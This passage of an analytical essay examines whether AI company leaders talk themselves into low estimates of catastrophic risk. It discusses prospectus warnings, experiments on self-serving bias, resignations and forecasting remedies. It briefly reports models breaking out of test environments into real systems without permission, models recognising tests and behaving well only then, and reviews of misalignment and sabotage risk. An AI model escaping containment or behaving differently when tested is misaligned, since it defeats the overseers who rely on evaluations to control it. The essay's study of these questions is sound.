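Some critics think the fourth belief is the profitable one. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that Amodei's January essay was a pitch deck as well as a warning, because calling a technology the most consequential in history attracts investors while it cautions the public. The claim to be the responsible company also sets Anthropic apart from competitors, and the claim that China is catching up makes investing in the next funding round seem patriotic. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

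A small calculation shows how a warning could raise the price of a company. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10 per cent chance of building technology worth $10 trillion. A frightening essay persuades him that the chance is really 20 per cent, but also that the technology, if built, has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless:

value before the warning: 0.10 × $10 trillion = $1 trillion

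value after the warning: 0.20 × 0.90 × $10 trillion = $1.8 trillion

The essay has frightened him and made him willing to pay 80 per cent more. Even the deduction for catastrophe may be too large, since refusing to buy wouldn't protect him and his cash would also be worthless after an extinction.

However, the warning may also persuade governments to stop the company from selling what it builds. If the investor gives this a probability of *r*, the shares are worth $1.8 trillion × (1 − *r*). With these invented figures, the warning raises the shares above their original value of $1 trillion unless *r* is more than about 44 per cent. People who think warnings of doom attract investment and people who think they invite regulation disagree partly about the size of *r*.

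The timing of the funding round is weak evidence that warnings attract investors. Investors had probably been negotiating the $30 billion deal since before the essay came out, and a company that often publishes warnings and often raises money will sometimes do both in the same month. The New Republic also finds Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, too modest for someone who genuinely expects systems that could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. But the same article argues that no company could stop, because employees would defect and China would carry on. Someone who believed that might sincerely propose modest remedies.

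One reply to the critics is that leaders voiced these fears before they had anything to sell. Altman's blog post did come before any OpenAI product. But a new research organisation needs donors and researchers long before it needs customers, and Altman wrote the post in the year he was assembling OpenAI. Musk, one of his co-founders, was already worried about AI. The early date makes it unlikely that Altman invented the fear to sell software, but the fear may still have helped him recruit.

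People with no company to promote had raised the alarm even earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the project seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. So the idea that AI might kill everyone did not begin as corporate marketing, though companies can still use it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better point when they argue that a warning's profitability has no bearing on whether it is true.

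Obsolete replies instead that if fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia would be spreading it, but they mostly dismiss it. This is a convincing argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a less convincing one about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon has shops and warehouses to protect from a backlash against technology, while a young company with a single product has more to gain from persuading people that the product will change everything.

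The article also observes that Altman and Amodei became more optimistic as their companies grew and they had investors, lawyers and regulators to deal with. If talking about doom attracted money, they should have done it more. The pattern suggests that leaders of growing companies are rewarded for being reassuring, but it is based on a few statements up to 2024, and both companies issued new warnings in 2026. Obsolete also accepts that the leaders may have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing.

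The companies' behaviour towards regulators suggests that they see regulation as a cost. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements. Sceptics answer that talk of distant extinction can delay rules about present harms, or bring in rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't settle the matter, because that law costs a company of its size very little.

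Anthropic's stance has harmed it more elsewhere. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. The dispute concerned restrictions on use, so it does not show that officials punish warnings about extinction. But the prospectus also lists the company's views on safety as a liability, citing possible "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

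### What the prospectus leads with

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of the sales-pitch argument because it is the document in which the company asked the public for money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to list such extreme existential risks. Securities law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning may have been included more for legal reasons than to attract investors. But the law does not seem to require this particular warning. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its prospectus five months earlier. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes frank disclosures about the legal and regulatory risks of xAI's chatbot, but if Mills is right, SpaceX did not warn of human extinction.

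Anthropic's S-1 opens with the power of AI rather than its dangers, which suggests that warnings of doom don't sell shares. In the introduction, the company calls AI one of the most consequential technologies in human history and predicts that it will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The sentence on existential risk appears within some 90 pages of risk factors. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, finds in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Some of the risk factors would still put off any investor who took them seriously. One is that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

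Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares on 19 November, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. The sale doesn't show whether they liked the warning, ignored it, or bought in spite of it. Anthropic's choice of emphasis is more informative, because it suggests that the company and its bankers expected investors to pay for power and to need reassurance about danger.

### The belief that pays best

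AI leaders seem to be rewarded for believing at once that the technology is enormously powerful, that others will build it anyway, and that everyone is safer if their own company gets there first. Investors hear of a huge market, worried recruits get a reason to join, and regulators get a reason to restrain other companies. Simply saying that AI is safe does less for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose leaders have already signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. That message better suits Nvidia, which sells chips to all the AI developers.

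Whether the combination is true depends on a comparison:

effect of taking part = risk if the company builds − risk if it leaves the work to others

Suppose a chief executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if her company builds advanced AI and 25 per cent if it leaves the work to others. She can tell everyone that there is a one in five chance of disaster and still believe that her company is reducing the risk by five points. Now suppose the true figures are 20 and 18 per cent. Her public estimate is right, but her company is adding two points of risk. Her only error is in the second figure, which she uses to justify taking part and which no audience is likely to ask her for.

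AI leaders need to believe that the risk is lower with them than without them, which is a more modest claim than saying AI is safe in their hands. They do not need to believe that catastrophe is unlikely, and some gain from saying it is likely. The assumption that they need low-risk narratives is therefore about half right.

A company can warn about the systems of 2030, but it has to persuade customers and regulators that the model it is releasing this month is safe enough. Sometimes it also needs to claim that future systems will be safe, because they are part of its business plan. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond accepting outside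 evaluators. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will stay under human control. A leader who has made that promise and also has to keep up with rivals has a strong incentive to become confident quickly.

Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer accept that AI is less risky when Anthropic builds it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They agree with the company that AI is dangerous and that others are building it, but not that Anthropic's participation makes things better. That last belief is the one the company most needs to maintain among recruits who joined to prevent a catastrophe.

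## Whether AI leaders would come to believe that the risk is low

The head of an AI company has to win over investors, recruits and regulators for years, and for most of that time nobody can prove her wrong about the risk of catastrophe. These conditions seem to favor self-deception. But the experiments shifted people's beliefs by only a few percentage points, on questions such as how well they had done in a test. Concluding from this that a chief executive would stop worrying about catastrophe requires several further assumptions.

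### The inference in five steps

Anyone who expects AI leaders to talk themselves out of their fears has to accept five claims.

1. Audiences reward the leader for saying that the risk is low.
2. People who have to persuade others move their private beliefs towards the case they make.
3. They do this with the chance of a catastrophe as well as with test scores and debating facts.
4. Nothing in the leader's position corrects the error.
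5. The shift is large enough to turn a worried person into an unworried one.

The first claim is true of only some leaders. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic gain more by believing that their company lowers the risk than by believing that the risk is low. The evidence from Munich and the debating tournaments gives the second claim good support, whatever causes the shift in belief.

Nobody has tested whether AI leaders would come to believe that the risk is low. The Munich contestants were judging ten minutes of their own work, and the debaters had first heard their motion fifteen minutes earlier. AI leaders have usually thought about catastrophe for years and have a public record to stay consistent with, so their opinions may be harder to change. Assertive people, who one might expect to run companies, responded less than others to the prospect of the Munich interviews, and the gap in factual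 beliefs between the two sides of a debate was smaller among experienced debaters. But Melnikoff and Strohminger found that advocacy biased professional lawyers too, so practice at arguing does not reliably prevent this bias.

### Little chance of being proved wrong

The case for the fourth claim is strong. The Munich contestants learned their rank before they went home, and anyone could look up the debaters' facts. No one can check an estimate of the chance of extinction in these ways, and even years of experience would hardly test it.

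Suppose one executive puts the chance that AI kills everyone this decade at 20 per cent, and another puts it at 1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the first had given that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent:

0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24

Someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour the optimist by odds of about five to four. Nobody would survive the other outcome to learn from it. Poor information and a valuable prize are also the conditions that favoured self-deception in Ramírez and Marshall's simulations.

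A chief executive may also give the same account of her company for a decade, and the more audiences she has to persuade, the more she gains from believing it.

Smaller incidents give faster feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki may have believed this before the incidents. Still, his statement is strong evidence that bad news can reach the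 top of an AI company and that people there can say it openly.

An incident can also reassure managers. If they contain a breach and repair the safeguards, they may conclude that they will contain the next one too. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers similarly saw that a seal had burned only partway through and mistakenly took this as evidence of a safety margin.

### Leaders would die too

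The founder in the earlier examples gained from believing in her battery once other people bore most of the damage. Extinction, however, would kill AI leaders as well as their customers. A chief executive who thought her company was likely to kill her own children would surely stop, so she has a reason to judge the risk accurately that the battery founder lacks.

The strength of this reason depends on how much her own error adds to the danger. Suppose her false optimism leads her to release a model that a more careful company would have held back, and that this raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. She then faces an added one-in-a-thousand chance of an early death some years from now, and in the meantime she has the money, the status and the work. Many people would accept that risk. But the same increase means eight million expected deaths among eight billion people,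 so nearly all the expected harm falls on others, even though she would die with them.

An AI leader who is sure that rivals will build the technology anyway will think her own judgement matters even less. She might also live comfortably through a catastrophe that fell short of extinction. Even if she shares the danger, that doesn't guarantee she will judge it accurately. The pilot of Air Florida Flight 90 explained away his instrument readings even though his own life was at stake.

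The objection works better against large errors. A leader who deceived herself about a one in five chance that her next model would kill her would be risking her life for peace of mind. Fear for her own life therefore makes large distortions less likely, but modest ones remain possible.

### What the measured shifts would do to an estimate of 10 per cent

The inference is weakest at the fifth claim, as a calculation in log-odds shows. Percentage points work poorly for small probabilities, because subtracting the follow-up experiment's 6.4 points from an estimate of 5 per cent would give a negative probability. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no lower limit. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it will not. Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence also moves everyone's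 log-odds by the same amount.

In these units, the two shifts that Schwardmann and van der Weele measured in Munich are:

first experiment: ln(0.620/0.380) − ln(0.578/0.422) ≈ 0.175

follow-up: ln(0.608/0.392) − ln(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.262

A leader might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if she had nobody to persuade. Her log-odds would then be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.20. Subtracting the two shifts gives −2.37 and −2.46, or probabilities of 8.5 and 7.9 per cent.

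| Estimate with nobody to persuade | After the first experiment's shift | After the follow-up's shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.6% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 0.84% | 0.77% |

She would still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in twelve, which is a worried view. For her estimate to reach 1 per cent, her log-odds would have to fall by about 2.40, which is 9 times the larger shift and 14 times the smaller one. Even a shift of 9 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval for the two experiments together, would leave her estimate at about 7 per cent.

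The result depends on the choice of scale. If the persuasion goal lowered every estimate by the same number of percentage points, 10 per cent would become 5.8 or 3.6 per cent. Nobody knows which scale describes people better at low probabilities, because the experiments tested beliefs in the middle of the range.

A small shift can still do harm when a decision is close. In the earlier example, the chief executive's company adds to the danger because the true risk is 20 per cent if it builds advanced AI and 18 per cent if it leaves the work to others. If the need to persuade lowers only her first figure, to 16 or 17 per cent, she will conclude that her company is making the world safer. She will still be frightened of AI, but she will be wrong about the comparison that justifies her job. Shifts of the size seen in laboratory studies explain this kind of mistake far better than they explain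 a leader who has stopped being afraid.

### What repetition might add

If each pitch moved a leader as far as the Munich interviews moved the contestants, and the shifts added up, her estimate of the risk would fall from 10 to 1 per cent in 9 to 14 pitches. She could give that many pitches in one funding round. Nobody has measured whether shifts accumulate like this.

The little evidence available suggests that the effects of repeated pitches level off. The gaps between the two sides in the debates did not grow significantly during an hour of arguing. If each pitch moved her half as far as the one before, the total shift could never exceed twice the first, and her estimate would settle between 6 and 7.5 per cent. For her estimate to eventually approach 1 per cent, each pitch would have to be at least 89 per cent as effective as the last, even if the first produced the larger of the two shifts.

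Over ten years in a job, however, a leader not only gives pitches but also chooses her advisers, reads what her staff send her and makes promises that would be embarrassing to withdraw. Any of these could lower her estimate of the risk more than a laboratory session could, or a sceptical colleague could raise it again between meetings. A researcher could learn a good deal by following founders through a funding round and paying them for accurate private forecasts of something checkable, such as next quarter's sales, before the first pitch and after each later one.

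### Optimists, liars and people who are right

Leaders could believe that the risk is low without having persuaded themselves of it. Ten researchers might put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 7, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 per cent, an average of 20 per cent. If only those at 10 per cent or below are willing to work on advanced AI, the six who join will average 5 per cent. An outsider might conclude that the company had made its staff complacent, though none of them had changed their minds.

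AI leaders who think the risk is low may have thought so before they had anything to sell, rather than persuading themselves afterwards. The experiments ruled out this kind of selection by assigning people at random, but AI leaders aren't chosen at random. Their public statements can't show which happened, because they had audiences from the start. Selection also doesn't always favour optimists, since Anthropic drew most of its early staff from people who were already worried about AI.

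Leaders may also say less than they believe. Announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This is one man's account of unnamed colleagues, but if it is accurate, they still have their fears and only tone them down in public, which is close to the opposite of what Trivers's hypothesis predicts.

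Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects a different kind of insincerity. Axios quotes him complaining that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, with OpenAI's resistance to compulsory outside audits in several states as an example. A company could oppose a particular audit law and still sincerely fear its own technology, but expressions of alarm can be as insincere as reassurances.

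In practice the explanations overlap. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, an internet forum post, describes a fictional manager called Alan who wants a big house and a good university for his daughter. Alan pushes away thoughts of catastrophe because they threaten these plans, and he also knows that his company's press office would not let him voice them. When a journalist asks about the risk, he praises his company's testing, which is the same answer a self-deceiver, a liar or a frightened employee would give.

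A leader could also come to believe that the risk is low by examining the evidence carefully. The same post acknowledges that there are rational arguments for dismissing the risk. Leaders see internal test results that outsiders do not, and for existing models a low estimate may be correct. METR, an independent evaluator, tentatively agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models as of that July was low. Whether later models will be safe is much harder to judge. Informed people's estimates of that risk differ by a factor of fifty or more, and they could all be honest.

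### Insiders who say they are afraid

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's post. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

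The simplest form of the inference would not lead us to expect Hubinger's high estimate, which he volunteered while working for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Joe Benton, a former member of Hubinger's team, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger means the figure sincerely, and that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in them. Evidently, someone can work at a leading AI company for years and still think the risk is high.

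A shift of the size found in Munich could still have lowered any such estimate. Adding the two shifts back to 10 per cent gives 11.7 and 12.6 per cent, so an employee who says 10 might have said 12 in another job, but no one can observe the same person in both jobs. Public statements don't measure private belief, either. Safety researchers are also hard to use as a test of the hypothesis, because their colleagues expect them to look for danger, while the people who raise the money face different audiences.

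Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Axios and The Washington Times, 2026). If persuading others that the risk is low led people to believe it, senior staff should be less concerned, since they presumably do more of the persuading. But the remark is weak evidence, because it is an impression and not a survey. The pattern may also reflect who joined first, since many early recruits were worried about AI risk and are probably senior by now.

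### What a resignation can show

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up money for a belief is good evidence of holding it, as when a founder takes shares in place of salary. The evidence is imperfect because Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and the post had drawn more than 115 million views, which are valuable to anyone with a message to spread.

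Coxon's comments about the people who stayed are more relevant to the hypothesis. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its rivals, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing ahead. In an interview with *Time* that The Bhutanese reprinted, he said that many colleagues agreed the industry's course was dangerous but had come to accept the race, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Benton likewise says that former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building, and that safety researchers across the industry feel trapped.

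If these accounts are right, the job has shaped what people believe about their rivals rather than what they believe about the risk. They can think catastrophe is quite likely and still come to work if they are sure somebody worse would take their place. They may be right about that. But an exaggerated fear of competitors would be more convenient for them than a reduced fear of AI, and much harder for outsiders to notice, because they would still sound very worried.

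Public resignations are a biased sample, since people who stay rarely announce it. The attention a resignation gets also doesn't measure how many insiders agree with it. Fortune (2026) points out that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to amplify his warning, whereas by the time Coxon left, most Americans opposed new data centres.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly criticized OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes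 his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's opinion about how a company learns suggests a way for its leaders to become overconfident without wanting to, though it isn't direct evidence of what they privately think about extinction. A company that fixes each failure builds up a record of solved problems, but that record can include only failures the company survived. Managers commit selection neglect if they treat the record as a fair sample of what might go wrong.

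### Yoshua Bengio's confession

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to develop the methods behind modern AI, has given a clear first-hand account of motivated reasoning about AI, although he wasn't running an AI company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find a solution in time, until ChatGPT's release persuaded him otherwise.

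Bengio's account supports the idea that able people can deceive themselves about AI risk, but it offers little support for Trivers's theory. The motive he describes is attachment to his work, not a need to persuade investors or regulators. In his account, the self-deception also ended when the evidence became too strong to explain away. He is recalling this from memory, and he now has good reason to present his former optimism as a mistake, though some of it may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

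Bengio also infers beliefs from behaviour. He says Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very like his own at the United Nations in September, yet the heads of the big companies do not act as people would if they truly believed they had a choice. That may well be true, but their behaviour has several possible explanations. Leaders who race ahead while warning of disaster may privately consider the risk small, or they may consider it large and think that stopping would only hand the lead to someone worse. Bengio rejects this second argument, but leaders could sincerely believe it even if it is wrong.

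Bengio concedes that there are reasons to stay, such as access to information that the public lacks, but asks employees who put safety first to leave. If they do, the remaining staff will be more optimistic on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. In the earlier example of six researchers, the one who puts the risk at 10 per cent would presumably leave first, and the average estimate would fall from 5 per cent to 4.

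### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Launching it would have been easier to explain to investors. The leaders acted on results showing that the model fell short, whatever they wanted to believe about it.

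But the company could test the finished model, which left far less room for wishful thinking than a forecast about superintelligence does. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million might also have shelved the model to avoid lawsuits, angry customers or another embarrassing incident. Holding it back also supports the claim that AI is being developed carefully. The decision is therefore good evidence that safety tests can change what OpenAI does, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

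### Critics also persuade for a living

Campaigners against AI companies also have to win over donors, recruits and politicians, which would be easier if they believed everything they said. Nearly every condition that makes self-deception plausible for AI leaders applies to them too. The evidence is just as ambiguous. A decade without a catastrophe would count against their forecasts only by odds of five to four, and a campaigner could reply that her warnings had prevented one. If the danger is small and her campaign delays useful medicines, her mistake will harm patients.

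Critics are also selected for their beliefs, since people who decide that the risk is low tend to leave organisations that exist to prevent it. Each of the forum post's five reasons for dismissing the danger also has a counterpart that favours believing in it. A campaigner's salary may depend on the danger, her friends may think less of her if she becomes less worried, and films have given her vivid pictures of how the world might end.

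The same test has to apply to Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. In his appeal to researchers to leave the big companies, Bengio also invites them to join groups like LawZero, mentions a plan to raise billions more, and says he has never been more confident that humanity is on a path to controllable AI. He notes that LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one kind of pressure, but it still needs funders and recruits, and it benefits when they believe that the future is safer with LawZero in it. AI companies benefit from the equivalent belief about themselves, though the benefit doesn't make the belief false in either case.

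The head of a successful AI company can make billions, a larger incentive than campaigners have. Most campaigners could earn more elsewhere, and people such as Coxon gave up money to become critics. Forgoing money makes it more likely that these critics mean what they say, but it doesn't make their estimates more accurate, since someone who has given up a career for a belief has another reason to keep it.

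The log-odds calculation also applies to shifts in the other direction. Suppose two people privately agree on a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one goes to work for an AI company while the other joins a campaign against it. After shifts of the size found in Munich, the first would say about 8 per cent and the second about 12. Real disagreements are far wider. Estimates of 1 per cent and 50 per cent are 4.6 apart in log-odds, and two opposite shifts would account for only about a tenth of that distance. Unless repetition adds much more than anyone has measured, most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as what people believed before they chose a side and how they read the arguments.

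## How a persuader's estimates can be kept accurate

People judge evidence more fairly if they examine it before they know which side they will argue. Someone who already has a side can correct part of her bias by writing down the weaknesses of her own case. Experiments, mostly on students, support both claims. Nobody has tested these remedies on people who run companies, so the case for applying them to forecasts of catastrophe rests largely on analogy.

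### Reading the file before learning one's side

The mock trial in which opponents disagreed about a fair settlement tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Some learned their side before reading the file, and others learned it afterwards, just before they negotiated. Of the pairs who knew their side first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who read the file first. The two sides' predictions of what a judge would award differed by about $18,600 on average when they knew their side before reading, and by $6,900 when they did not.

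Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so self-interest alone cannot explain the extra failures to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) replicated the study and also found fewer settlements when people knew their side first, but the effects were about half as large on average. A company relying on this finding should plan for the smaller benefit.

In 2020, Uri Gneezy, Marta Serra-Garcia and two colleagues reported a similar result for investment advice. Advisers who assessed an investment before learning about their commission were less biased than those who assessed it afterwards. Both groups knew about the commission when they made their recommendations, so greed alone would have affected them equally. Advisers who had already formed an honest opinion apparently found it harder to convince themselves otherwise.

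Outside the laboratory, people rarely get to read the case file before they know which side they are on. A driver who has hit a motorcyclist, for example, knows his side before any lawyer opens a file.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy for people who already have a side. They gave the same motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they did not settle, the judge's decision applied. The results counted towards their course grades.

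After reading the file, students in about half the pairs were told in a note that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. They were asked to list the weaknesses in theirs, but did not have to show the list to their opponent.

| Outcome | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
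| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues concluded that students who listed the weaknesses in their own case showed no self-serving bias. That conclusion is too strong, because only 23 pairs made lists. The remaining gap of $4,676 could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of more than $16,000. Making a list clearly reduced the bias, but may not have eliminated it.

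The note also warned students about the bias, but the warning was probably not what helped. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that telling negotiators about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. A reminder did not help Spamann's law students either, and debaters stay biased even though their adjudicators can predict the bias. Still, the study could not rule out an effect of the warning, because no group received it without also having to write a list.

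Listing weaknesses would help most if people are biased because they have thought of arguments for only one side. If they bias themselves in order to persuade, some of the bias should remain afterwards. The small remaining gap therefore slightly favours the first explanation, but there were too few pairs to settle the question.

The battery founder would have to write down the burnt packs, which she had explained away as a bad batch. But she can list only the weaknesses she knows about, and she stopped testing after one good result, whereas the students had all 27 pages of evidence in front of them. She also has less reason than they did to do the exercise. More accurate predictions saved the students legal fees, but becoming less sure of her battery may make her slightly less convincing to investors, so her board would probably have to insist that she do it.

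### How quickly feedback corrects an inflated belief

Chance, Gino and colleagues studied how people respond when results repeatedly contradict a flattering belief in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015). In their first experiment, 71 people took four ten-question general-knowledge tests, earning 25 cents for every correct answer. About half found the answers printed at the bottom of the first test, along with a request to do their own work. This group reported an average of 7.9 correct answers, compared with 4.5 for the others, so evidently many of them had used the printed answers.

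The remaining tests had no answer key. Before each one, people looked over the questions and predicted their score, and afterwards they marked their answers. The table shows how far their predictions exceeded their scores.

| Test | People who had the key on the first test | People who never had a key |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.34 questions | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | 0.17 |

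After one disappointing score, people who had used the answer key were still clearly too optimistic about the third test. By the fourth, their overestimate was no longer statistically significant.

In a second experiment with 148 people, those who had an answer key on the first test got another on the third. They overestimated their scores by 0.51 questions on the second test and by 0.47 on the fourth. Chance and colleagues conclude that a new opportunity to cheat revived the self-deception and undid what people had learned from their result without a key.

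The evidence for this revival is weaker than the article's title suggests. The overestimate of 0.47 after a second chance to cheat is barely larger than the 0.42 in the first experiment, where nobody had a second chance. Only the larger figure was statistically significant, but it came from a larger sample (80 people against 36). The difference looks bigger relative to people who never had a key (0.56 against 0.25), though those figures come from separate experiments. A proper test would have included, in the same experiment, a group who had the key only once. In 2021 a journal retracted a different paper by two of the four authors because it contained fabricated data, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

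The overestimates may not be self-deception either. Someone who has just read an answer can honestly feel that she would have known it. Whatever the cause, people corrected their estimates only after getting results that the answer key had not inflated, and AI companies do not always have such results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score could mislead managers just as the answer key misled the participants.

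### Recording, separating and scoring forecasts

A company could have its leaders write down their estimates of risk before a funding round and again afterwards. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 per cent in March and 8 per cent in September. Her odds of catastrophe have fallen by a factor of about 1.6:

(0.12 / 0.88) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 1.57

She should therefore be able to name evidence that is about 1.6 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If she has only met investors since March, she has no such evidence.

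The timing experiments support this only by analogy. She knew in March that she would soon be raising money, and had probably raised it before, so her first estimate may already have been biased. Comparing the two estimates can reveal a change during the round but not an error present from the start. She could also list the best reasons for thinking her estimate too low, much as the business students did. Her lawyers might object to all of this, because a written estimate of 12 per cent would be awkward evidence if the company had told investors the risk was negligible.

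A company can also leave forecasting to people who never pitch. The closest test of this comes from the debating tournaments, where adjudicators, who had no side to argue, gave more accurate answers than debaters. But the adjudicators did not work for either team, while a company's forecasters may own its shares and be friends with the people who pitch.

Anthropic has separated some of these roles. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four people as authors of the main report and two others as internal reviewers, and METR reviewed it externally. This gives someone the job of finding fault. Nobody has compared the forecasts of companies that divide the work this way with those of companies that do not. Separation also does not help if the people in charge ignore the forecasters, as NASA's managers ignored the engineers who opposed launching *Challenger*.

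Scoring forecasts would give leaders the kind of repeated feedback that Chance and colleagues studied. The company can't score a forecast of extinction, but it can score forecasts of smaller events, such as a model getting out of a test environment this year. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 possible incidents a 5 per cent chance, so she expects two, but six happen. If her figures were right and the incidents were unrelated, six or more would happen only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so she has probably been too optimistic.

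Scoring is much worse at detecting small errors. A shift of the size found in Munich would lower an estimate of 10 per cent to about 8. If events that a forecaster rated at 8 per cent happened 10 per cent of the time, the gap would become statistically significant only after roughly 700 forecasts. A company could therefore use scores to identify someone who is wildly overconfident, but not someone whose job has made her slightly too hopeful. Being good at forecasting incidents also doesn't prove that someone is good at forecasting catastrophes.

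Rewarding good scores might add little, since offering debaters a tenfold prize for accuracy after they had prepared had no clear effect. Forecasters who knew about the scoring from the start might look at the evidence differently, but nobody has tested that either.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers do not have to raise money for the company they review. It is unknown whether they make the private beliefs of the company's leaders more accurate, but METR's work on Anthropic shows what such reviewers can find and what the public sees.

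In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its main reasons were that the models probably lacked strong abilities they could hide from the company, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

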